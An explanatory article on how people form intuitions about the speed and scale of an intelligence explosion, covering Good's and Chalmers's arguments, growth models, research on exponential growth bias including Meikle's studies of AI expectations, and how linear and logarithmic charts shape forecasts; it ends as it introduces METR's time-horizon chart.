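# How people form intuitions about the scale and speed of an intelligence explosion

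## What is an intelligence explosion, and what has to be imagined?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Each gain makes the next one faster or larger. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it ran far enough, it would produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

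Researchers have written equations for an intelligence explosion, but most people judge it by intuition, which here means without an explicit model. Someone may feel sure that AI will remake the world within five years, or that it will level off as other technologies have, without having a growth rate or limit in mind. Experts can make such judgments too, and the judgments can be right. To form one, a person has to imagine two unfamiliar things, a process that speeds up as it goes and a mind well beyond any human one.

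### Good's argument

The founding statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the mathematician I. J. Good (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

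In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explained the repetition that Good had passed over quickly. He supposed that people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

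Chalmers acknowledged that this argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems, and that no disaster, lack of motivation, deliberate ban or other obstacle stops the machines from using their abilities. Even under these assumptions, intelligence could keep increasing but stay below a limit. Machines that scored 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and so on, would improve at every step and never reach 2. The argument also doesn't establish how long each step takes.

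In a note to an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good explained that "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he expected medicine to make giant strides every month. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought the odds were against it. In the 1965 paper, he guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. This was his answer to B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Bowden had pictured a machine that reaches the human level and stays there. Good thought the remark showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the explosion altogether.

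### The speed explosion

A separate argument concerns how fast the designers work, and it needs no machine cleverer than a human. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of engineering work, and that human-level AI takes over the engineering, running on the computers it designs. The first doubling takes two years. The AI now runs twice as fast and gets through two years' work in one calendar year, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and the total is

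2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half of the time left before year four, so the doublings get closer together but never pass that date. After three doublings, the machines run at 8 times their original speed and six months remain. After ten, they run at 1,024 times that speed and less than a day and a half remains.

This tidy series is a later simplification, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) tracked the computing power that a dollar buys, which was then doubling about every four years. In his model, a steady budget buys artificial researchers, who join human computer scientists in making computing cheaper. The more researchers there are, the faster the price of computing falls, and the more artificial researchers the next dollar buys. When the artificial community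 has grown as large as the human one, the doubling time falls from four years to two. The equations reach infinity between about 5 and 22 years after the start, depending on the budget. Solomonoff did not take this literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He settled for a research community that grows at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

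Chalmers also expects physical limits to end the series, though he doubts that human thought is anywhere near them. He treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent. A machine might think a thousand times faster than a person but have only thoughts that a person could have had, or each machine might be much more intelligent than the last but take twenty years to build. The arguments are most powerful together. If every generation is twice as fast and also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass any finite level within the same four years.

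### Speed, scale and takeoff

Forming a view of an intelligence explosion therefore means judging both its speed and its scale. Speed is how quickly capability rises (in "speed explosion", the word referred only to the pace of the hardware, which is one possible driver of that rise). Scale is how far above human level the rise ends and how much the world changes as a result. Chalmers illustrates the scale people have in mind when he defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

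The word "explosion" suggests both large scale and high speed, so the two are easy to confuse. A climb to superintelligence that took a century would be enormous in scale but slow. A leap within one month to slightly above the best human researchers, followed by a plateau, would be fast but fairly small. Scale and speed do influence each other, as *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains. If the physical limits are further off, more total progress is possible, and progress can accelerate for longer and reach a higher top speed. Forethought guessed, with large uncertainty, that software for training AI could become about a trillion times more efficient before it met such limits.

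Takeoff is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In the slow takeoff that *Superintelligence FAQ* describes, AI reaches the level of an average human, and some people then remain smarter than the machines for another fifty years, which leaves time to test the machines repeatedly and build institutions around them. Chalmers thought "within decades" was a conservative estimate for the step to superintelligence and "within years" was not unreasonable, and he noted that some would say days.

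### Three shapes of growth

Behind these disagreements lies a question about the shape of a curve, and a small example shows what is at issue. Let C stand for the capability of AI. It starts at 1 and grows at the rate of C^a per year:

dC/dt = C^a

The exponent a expresses how strongly present capability increases the rate of further gains. With a = 0 there is no feedback, and capability grows linearly, by 1 every year. With a = 1 the rate of gain is proportional to capability, so growth is exponential and C doubles about every eight months for as long as the process lasts. With a = 2, doubling the capability quadruples the rate of gain. The first doubling takes six months, the second three months, and the third six weeks. Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking in this way is superexponential.

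| Years elapsed | a = 0 (linear) | a = 1 (exponential) | a = 2 (superexponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.105 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | vertical |

The speed explosion is the last column stretched from one year to four.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the same family of equations, which is common in economic models of self-improving AI. Any exponent above 1 makes the curve go vertical at some finite date. In one such model, where AI does all the research and research makes AI cheaper to run, Ord shows that the exponent equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra researchers add after accounting for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is superexponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that the gain from more AI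 researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, another 2026 paper, also identifies diminishing returns to research effort as the obstacle that a software-driven explosion has to overcome. In 2025 Forethought estimated a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone would overcome a version of this obstacle, leaving aside human bottlenecks such as regulation.

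People who model an intelligence explosion with a curve that goes vertical claim that it might fit a long stretch of the real path before something else takes over. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes intelligence would become infinite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that in natural finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before the vertical point and bend the curve into an S. Superexponential growth also doesn't have to approach a vertical line. If the generation time (the time one round of the improvement loop takes) can't fall below some minimum, capability can outgrow every exponential and still be finite at every date.

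Much of the public evidence about AI growth comes in charts with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On such a chart, exponential growth is a straight line, linear growth flattens out, and superexponential growth bends upward. The bend can be hard to see. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the combined revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale, and the line looks nearly straight, even though revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annual rate, 8-fold in 2026 up to that point. This is because a logarithmic axis shows an eightfold rise as less than twice as tall as a 3.2-fold one.

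### What early data leave open

After a tenth of a year, the three curves in the table are within about 1% of each other, so someone measuring capability with an error of a few percent could not tell which one they were on. By the time the difference is clear, the fastest curve is close to reaching infinity. Curves with closer exponents are even harder to tell apart. After a tenth of a year, capability with a = 1.1 is only one part in two thousand higher than with a = 1. Yet the curve with a = 1.1 reaches infinity at year 10, when the curve with a = 1 is at about 22,000.

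Real capability is also much harder to measure than C, because nobody agrees on its unit, and the choice of unit can change the shape of the curve. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, uses computer chess to cast doubt on the explosion. The ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially, which suggests that exponential inputs produce only linear progress. But chess ratings are a kind of logarithmic scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. It is correct to call this progress either linear or exponential, but the two descriptions leave very different impressions.

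As of late 2026, AI does a growing share of AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 warning to policymakers, opens with a figure from the developer Anthropic, which reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The evaluation organisation METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. People disagree about whether AI's improvements to AI will compound, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an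 AI system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

A doubling in the pace of progress could be a single boost that then fades or the start of superexponential growth. The data can't yet distinguish the two, so people who want an answer now rely on the slope of a chart, a comparison with evolution or a nuclear chain reaction, or a story about the next five years. Estimating without calculating is a poor way to correct these intuitions, since people tend to underestimate even ordinary exponential growth that way.

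Modelling with equations still requires this kind of judgment, because someone has to choose the equations. Ord gives the example of growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes vertical. Such growth is impossible if the modeller assumes that the rate of gain is some power of capability, but possible if the rate can be capability multiplied by its own logarithm. The rate would take that form if each artificial researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. The data available so far do not show which assumption is right.

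## How well do people judge accelerating growth without calculating?

People who estimate exponential growth without calculating usually guess far too low. This tendency, called exponential growth bias, is well established, and researchers have found it in judgments of pollution, savings, pond weed and epidemics. In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a dissertation in business administration, Meikle (2018) argued that the same bias makes people underestimate AI. The evidence for that claim is much weaker than the evidence for the bias itself, and one of Meikle's own studies went against it.

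### The early experiments

Research on the bias began with *Misperception of exponential growth*, which the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. They showed people a table or graph of a steeply rising series, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one of these experiments, 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

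Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, modelled how people typically continue an exponential series. In their model, people multiply by a constant factor at every step, but the factor is much too small. The model's parameter β is the share of the true exponent that people use. A β of 1 would be exactly right, and the typical value was below 0.2. For example, each number in the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 is about 2.7 times the one before. A person with β = 0.2 continues it as if it grew by 22% per step instead of 172%. After five more steps, that person reaches about 400, less than a fiftieth of the correct value of 22,026. A longer series did not help, as the paper's title indicates.

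In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones. When the series consisted of numbers, about a quarter of the participants extended it correctly. Every growing quantity has an inverse that shrinks. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling, the price of a fixed amount of computing keeps halving, and the falling price may be easier to extend.

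Psychologists disagreed about the form of the error. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that people extend a series as a polynomial, a curve that rises like squares or cubes and eventually falls behind any exponential. A more recent model, by the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, treats a person's belief as a weighted mixture of linear and exponential growth. Both accounts allow for people who notice that growth is accelerating but underestimate by how much.

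Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, reviewed a seminal experiment on how lay people extrapolate exponential growth and judged it seriously flawed, although researchers were citing it more and more. Hamann took the case as a reminder that experienced researchers also readily underestimate exponential dynamics. The paper's statement of significance doesn't name the experiment, so that statement alone doesn't show whether it was the 1975 work. Still, the criticism is a reason to put little weight on exact figures from the 1970s, including the values of β. The general finding holds whichever study was flawed, because later researchers found the bias again with new participants and different tasks.

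### Judging an epidemic

In March 2020, while coronavirus cases were growing exponentially, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans recruited online to guess the total number of cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The averaged guesses lay almost on a straight line, and participants underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7% on average. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they misjudged the slope rather than simply underestimating the number of cases. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

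Part of this flatness could arise because people who have a rough idea of the week's case numbers, but don't know the daily figures, tend to put their five guesses close together, which alone makes the slope too shallow. That explanation fits less well with the third study by Lammers and colleagues, which was about the future. They told everyone the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked for the number 15 days later. Some participants answered at once. Others first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher. They were also more supportive of social distancing. Another of the studies partly corrected people's picture of the past week with a three-sentence warning that many forget how the spread speeds up.

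In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) tested whether the wording of the growth rate matters. On 25 and 26 March 2020, they gave 227 students at Swiss universities a story about a country with 974 infections. The students came from fields such as law, medicine and architecture, and the researchers excluded those studying mathematics, science and engineering. One group read that infections grew by 26% per day, the other that they doubled every three days. Both describe the same growth, which leads to about a million infections after 30 days. The researchers asked participants to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

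In the group that read the percentage, 90% guessed too low, and the median answer was 15,000, or about four doublings in a month when the correct number was ten. In the group that read the doubling time, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000, or about eight doublings. At a slower rate of 9% per day, or one doubling every eight days, the shares who guessed too low fell to 65% and 41%, and the second group's median answer was slightly too high.

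The doubling time may help mainly because it makes the arithmetic easier. Thirty days contain ten periods of three days, and ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, which many people can work out in their heads. Using the equivalent daily growth rate of 26% means multiplying by 1.26 thirty times, which is hard to do mentally. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so growth of 10% a year means a doubling about every seven years. Schonger and Sele recommend that schools teach this rule.

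Participants also estimated how many infections the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% per day. The correct answer is about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600 in the group that read percentages and 82,000 in the group that read doubling times. Most participants gave an answer that differed from the gap between their own two forecasts, and about 70% of those named a smaller benefit than their forecasts implied. People can therefore misjudge the difference between a faster and a slower future by more than the errors in their two forecasts suggest.

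The bias nearly disappeared when students were instead asked how long it would take to reach a million infections. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports the whole experiment, with 459 students, in which two further groups read the same story and answered this question.

| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
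|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% per day | Infections after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Infections after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% per day | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |

The median participant in each of these groups got the date exactly right. The same error also looks smaller in days than in cases. When infections grow by 26% per day, being wrong by a factor of ten about their number is equivalent to being wrong by ten days about the date. This difference matters for AI because surveys usually ask people *when* machines will reach some level of ability, and rarely *how much* more capable machines will be in a given year.

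### Knowing about the bias

Most of the Swiss students knew about the bias. Near the end of the experiment, Schonger and Sele showed them the question about the faster growth again and asked how most other participants had answered. Of those who had read percentages, 83% believed that most others had guessed too low, as did 91% of those who had read doubling times. The students had mostly guessed too low themselves. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants also strongly underestimated growth while the pandemic was making exponential curves a daily topic. The size of their error depended on the axis of the chart.

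People can know that an error is common without knowing how large their own is. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered participants help with the arithmetic for a price. The amount participants were willing to pay had little relation to how much the help would have improved their answers. Lessons about exponential growth have had mixed results. Schonger and Sele cite some experiments in which a lesson reduced the bias and others in which it made almost no difference.

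People have to recognise that a process is exponential before they can correct for the bias, and this is harder because many people think "exponential" means "very fast". An economy that grows by 1% a year is growing exponentially, although it takes about seventy years to double, and an epidemic can spread slowly for weeks before anyone notices that its growth is exponential. Schonger and Sele consider this misconception potentially dangerous, because people who hold it may dismiss exponential growth in its early stages, when the numbers are still small.

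### Meikle's studies of AI

Meikle applied this research to AI in six studies of Americans recruited online. The third tested only arithmetic intuition and did not involve AI. In it, 455 people imagined that a bank gave them one dollar and paid a fixed return every year, then guessed, without calculating, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years.

| Yearly return | Correct sum after 20 years | Share who guessed too low | Correct sum after 40 years | Share who guessed too low |
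|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | $45.26 | 79.2% |
| 25% | $86.74 | 79.5% | $7,523 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | $11.1 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | $1.1 trillion | 94.9% |

At 10% over 20 years, most people guessed too low, but the majority was small enough that chance could just about explain it. At 50%, almost everyone was wrong by a huge margin. The errors Meikle reports for this rate imply a median guess of about $40 after 20 years and about $135 after 40 years, when the correct sum is over $11 million. Meikle measured accuracy mainly by the difference in dollars between the guess and the correct sum. That difference would grow with the sums even if people were always wrong by the same proportion, so it exaggerates how much worse the guesses become. But the proportional error also grew, as the median guess fell from about 1% of the correct sum after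 20 years to about 0.001% after 40.

The other studies were about AI itself. In the first, from September 2017, 213 people predicted the year when computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks. According to Meikle, computers had already done four of them. The median participant expected a machine to beat a professional poker player in 2020, but one had done so earlier in 2017. The median prediction for matching images better than a human was also 2020, though Meikle dates this to 2015. For each of these four tasks, between 5% and 15% of participants thought computers would never manage it.

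This does suggest that the public had not kept up with the news, but it doesn't show that people misjudged a growth curve, because no participant saw a series of past results and extended it too cautiously. They had not heard about a poker tournament. The date for another task, identifying types of cancer, is also debatable, because Meikle's main example was a television report on IBM's Watson system, which had mostly recommended the same treatments as doctors. The list also included four tasks that machines had clearly not done, so the study could have shown people overestimating what machines had achieved. The typical participant did not overestimate them on these tasks. The median year was 2030 for hosting a game show and 2050 for organising a fundraiser, and more than half thought that a machine would never write a blockbuster screenplay or found a religion.

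In the second study, Meikle asked 388 lay people the questions from two older surveys of experts. Meikle expected them to give later dates for human-level AI than the experts had, but they gave earlier ones. One question was about machines that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median lay answers were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2055 for a 90% chance, compared with 2045 and 2075 for experts. The other question was about a computer that could pass for a human in an hour of typed conversation. Lay people gave 2030 for a 50% chance, ten years earlier than the experts had.

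The comparison has weaknesses. The experts answered between 2009 and 2013, several years before the lay people, and one of the surveys included only 21 experts. Meikle also points out that the experts could have been wrong. Still, if exponential growth bias shaped what people expect of AI, lay people should have given much later dates than the experts, but their dates were slightly earlier. One possible reason is that Meikle asked for dates, and the Swiss students had no trouble with dates either.

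In a pilot study, Meikle had also asked 100 people when self-driving cars would drive 90% of all miles in the United States. Their median answer was 2055. Meikle presented this as an example of people being unprepared, contrasting it with the AI researcher Stuart Russell's guess of 2025 or 2030, which Russell considered more pessimistic than most experts' views. But 2025 has passed without such a change, and the lay estimate may turn out to be more accurate.

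### Unwelcome conclusions

The remaining studies were about motivated reasoning, people's tendency to reach the conclusions they want to be true. Meikle suspected that people accept a rate of technological progress but reject unwelcome predictions that follow from it.

In the fourth study, 802 participants first chose from a list of ratios how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse. They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%, and were shown what their two answers implied after 50 years. For example, participants who answered that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. For half of the participants, the word "chimpanzee" replaced "human" throughout. Average agreement with the implied conclusion,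 on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.29 in the human version and 4.54 in the chimpanzee version.

The difference was statistically significant but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the answers. Among the 318 people who had chosen a growth rate of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, and the difference accounted for about 3% of the variation. People were slightly more reluctant to accept that computers would overtake humans than that they would overtake chimpanzees, but on the whole they leaned towards accepting both, since all four averages were above the midpoint of the scale.

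The gap could also have explanations other than motive. Anything far more intelligent than a human is also far more intelligent than a chimpanzee, so it is easier to believe that something will be a given number of times more intelligent than a chimpanzee than that it will be the same number of times more intelligent than a human, whatever people want to happen. The two groups may also have chosen different starting ratios and so read different conclusions.

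The fifth study varied the consequences directly. Its 639 participants rated their agreement with predictions, such as that machines will be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Some read only the prediction, while others also read either that this would free people to pursue their passions or that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain version, 4.15 for the pleasant one and 3.66 for the unpleasant one. The drop for the unpleasant version was about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Pleasant consequences did not raise agreement, so there was no sign of wishful thinking.

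Dislike is hard to tell from disbelief here, because each version made an additional claim about the world. In one pleasant statement, people would be able to sleep or watch films in self-driving cars by 2040, when no other cars would be on the road. In the unpleasant version, humans would no longer be permitted to drive. A reader who expected self-driving cars to be everywhere by then might still doubt that governments would ban people from driving, and that doubt need not be wishful thinking.

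The sixth study, with 909 participants, varied both the growth rate and whether the outcome was pleasant. Participants read that machines would either help or replace humans in 50,000 jobs, and that this number would then rise by 50,000 a year, 10% a year or 50% a year. They then rated their agreement that machines would help with, or take over, essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth rate. Those who read about help agreed more (4.09 on average) than those who read about replacement (3.48), a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Those who read about the slowest growth agreed somewhat more than those who read about the fastest, by 0.20 standard deviations.

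Meikle had predicted that the two effects would reinforce each other, so that fast growth would make an unpleasant outcome especially hard to accept, but the results did not show this. Meikle suggested that a larger sample might have revealed the effect, but with about 150 people in each of the six groups, a large interaction would probably have shown up. The effect of the growth rate is doubtful evidence of a bias, since a statement about the year 4516 allows almost 2,500 more years for something to happen than one about 2055. It is more surprising that this difference in time changed agreement so little, from 3.99 to 3.63.

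Meikle and Bonner returned to the subject in a 2024 journal article, *Unaware and Unaccepting*. According to a University of Kansas news item, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, their two experiments showed that people underestimate AI and reject unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves.

The news item also contains an accidental demonstration of the bias. It quotes Meikle as asking whether one would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and giving the value of the penny as more than 184 billion dollars. Doubling a penny 64 times gives

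2⁶⁴ cents ≈ 18.4 quintillion cents ≈ 184 quadrillion dollars.

The printed figure is too small by a factor of a million. A penny reaches about 176 billion dollars after 44 doublings, with 20 more still to come. The mistake, whether Meikle's or the reporter's, is easy to miss without calculating, because the printed and correct sums are both far more than a billion dollars and the lesson seems to work with either.

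### From the bias to beliefs about AI

Applying this research to AI is attractive because the same inference has sometimes worked for other technologies. Meikle gives the example of the human genome. In 1990, biologists set out to decode it in 15 years, although they had managed only one ten-thousandth of it in the year before. At that pace the work would have taken thousands of years, so a straight-line forecast would have ruled the plan out. But the biologists expected computing to keep getting faster, and they finished in 13 years. Doubling their output every year would have been enough to do so.

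The biologists could count the share of the genome they had decoded, but for AI it is often unclear what is growing. Meikle imagines a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver. Someone who assumes linear growth would consider it far from the goal, while exponential growth would put it only one tripling away. But nobody knows what 34% of a driver's capability is, or whether it can triple. The number of transistors on a chip can grow exponentially while the ability that matters to people rises steadily, in jumps or hardly at all. As with chess ratings, the choice of unit can change the shape of the curve. Showing that people underestimate AI would require a quantity that grows exponentially, matters for what AI does in the world, and is something people have expectations about.

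Exponential growth bias is an error people make when they try to combine a starting value and a growth rate. Many people have neither for AI. They may expect slow progress because a chatbot gave them a foolish answer, or fast progress because of a film, without estimating any growth curve. People may also expect slower progress without making an arithmetic error. Zhang, McDougle and Leonard (2025) studied how people expect learning curves to flatten, as they do when someone practises the piano. A person who thinks of AI as this kind of learner would expect its gains to get smaller, and would be wrong only if AI doesn't improve in the same way.

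The bias can also lead people to overestimate AI progress. If each new step in AI requires many times more computing power, money or research than the last, the difficulty grows exponentially, and people who underestimate that growth will expect AI to advance more easily than it does. An intelligence explosion depends on gains outpacing this difficulty, so a person who misjudges both could err in either direction. Over longer periods, a low guess may be correct because the growth stops. Schonger and Sele note that most or all real exponential processes reach some limit, so an S-shaped curve may describe the long run better.

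This affects how to interpret people who rejected conclusions that followed from their own answers. Someone who says that computers improve by 50% a year has probably not considered whether that rate will hold for 50 years. On hearing that the result is a machine 600,000 times more intelligent than a human, that person can accept the figure or decide, with good reason, that the rate can't last. Similarly, an investor who works out that a fund promising 50% a year for 40 years would turn $1 into $11 million should doubt the fund.

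But an extreme conclusion isn't necessarily false. Meikle cites an estimate that a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and ten million in 2002. A sceptic in 1968 could have called a forecast of that growth absurd with the same confidence as the investor, and would have been wrong. Engineers had many ways left to make transistors smaller, while no business can multiply its investors' money like that for decades. An extreme result is a good reason to examine the assumption of steady growth, but whether to reject the result depends on whether that assumption holds.

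Where the assumption does hold, the experiments probably understate how far intuition would fall short in an intelligence explosion, because they all used growth at a constant rate and the growth in an explosion would be superexponential. On the fastest of the three curves in the earlier table, capability doubles in the first six months. Someone who assumed that doubling time was fixed and did the arithmetic perfectly would expect capability after 0.99 years to be just under 4 times its starting level, but on the curve it is 100 times the starting level.

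## How do charts change what people expect?

People can forecast growth from a chart by extending the line by eye instead of multiplying. Their forecasts depend partly on the scale of the vertical axis. They tend to underestimate exponential growth on a linear scale and sometimes overestimate it on a logarithmic one. They also need to know what the axis measures, which many people who share the best-known chart of AI progress misunderstand.

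### Linear and logarithmic axes

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed students in Vilnius invented figures for daily coronavirus cases in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland. Some students saw the figures on a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, and the others saw them on a logarithmic axis. Everyone answered the same five questions. The researchers analysed the answers of 95 students, 47 in foreign languages and 48 in computer science.

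| Question | Correct on linear axis | Correct on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| When did Spain's daily cases rise more, from day 4 to 5 or from day 6 to 7? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |
| How many new Czech cases will there be on day 10? | guesses too low | guesses too high |

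Students described the data better with the linear axis. On the logarithmic chart, Spain's point for day 6 lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. That position means about 300, because 300 is three times 100 and 1,000 is roughly three times 300, but many students chose 500. On the next question, 52% of those with the logarithmic chart mistook two equal steps on the page for equal increases in cases.

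The logarithmic axis made it easier to see where the growth was heading. The Czech outbreak resembled Spain's but had started later, so its early numbers were low and looked like those of Finland's small outbreak on the linear chart. Its slope on the logarithmic chart was similar to Spain's.

The correct forecast for day 10 was 640. With the linear chart, the language students guessed 282 on average and the computer science students 414, showing the usual exponential growth bias. Students who guessed too high on the logarithmic chart may have misread the axis. A student who extended the line correctly to 640 but read the space between 100 and 1,000 as linear would report about 825.

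Computer science and language students did not differ significantly in accuracy at this stage, although the computer science students were more confident and found the questions easier. Everyone then saw two slides explaining their type of chart, followed by the same data with more labels and gridlines, and could change their answers. Among students with the logarithmic chart, the share answering the first question correctly rose from 35% to 89% for computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% for language students. Among students with the linear chart, the share who correctly answered which country Czech cases would follow rose from 61% to 93%. Their average forecasts for day 10 rose to 406 among language students and 615 among computer science students.

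No comparison group saw the better-labelled charts without the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from the labels or simply from a second look. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues themselves wondered whether the slides had taught students something or just made them think more carefully.

Earlier studies conflict on whether linear or logarithmic axes work better. In the 2021 study *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, forecasts were more accurate with logarithmic axes. But Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite a study in which people had more trouble describing and predicting growth with logarithmic charts, and another in which even professional ecologists interpreted linear charts more accurately. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies used different tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation, since one of the conflicting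 studies also tested predictions. The smoothness of the data may also matter. One earlier study found overestimates on logarithmic axes only when the points followed a perfect curve, as they did in Vilnius, and measurements of AI are much noisier.

The researchers had also decided in advance how the epidemic would continue. Someone looking at a chart of AI progress has to judge whether the growth will continue, and a logarithmic axis doesn't help them do that. It may even make continued growth look more natural, because a straight line shows no sign of a limit.

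### Kurzweil's charts of history

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used logarithmic charts to argue that people misjudge the course of technology. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of history with an exponential one. People who hold the linear view expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few. Kurzweil argued that the rate of change itself keeps growing, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

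One of Kurzweil's charts shows how much computing $1,000 could buy during the 20th century, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis, so the growth was faster than exponential. Other researchers can check this chart because calculations per second and dollars are measurable.

A more ambitious chart, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), covers billions of years of biology and technology. Each point is a milestone, such as the origin of life or the invention of printing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present, so the milestones seem to come faster and faster.

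The biologist PZ Myers and other critics objected that the choice of milestones can produce the straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Suppose someone lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes whatever the events were. People easily make such lists because they know the recent past in more detail. They may count the development of farming as one milestone, but the telephone, the computer and the personal computer as three. Someone making such a list in 1900 would have drawn a line that pointed to 1900.

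Kurzweil tried to avoid bias in his choice of events by combining 15 lists from different sources. The lists showed the same pattern, so it isn't just the result of his own choices, but everyone who made a list could have shared a preference for recent events. The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected the lists, interpreted the same history as the first half of an S-shaped curve.

### How METR's chart works

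METR's time-horizon chart, first published in March 2025, uses test results instead of historical milestones. The horizontal axis shows when each AI model came out. The vertical axis shows the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. Some other AI charts label this axis with stages of schooling, but working time is easier to measure.

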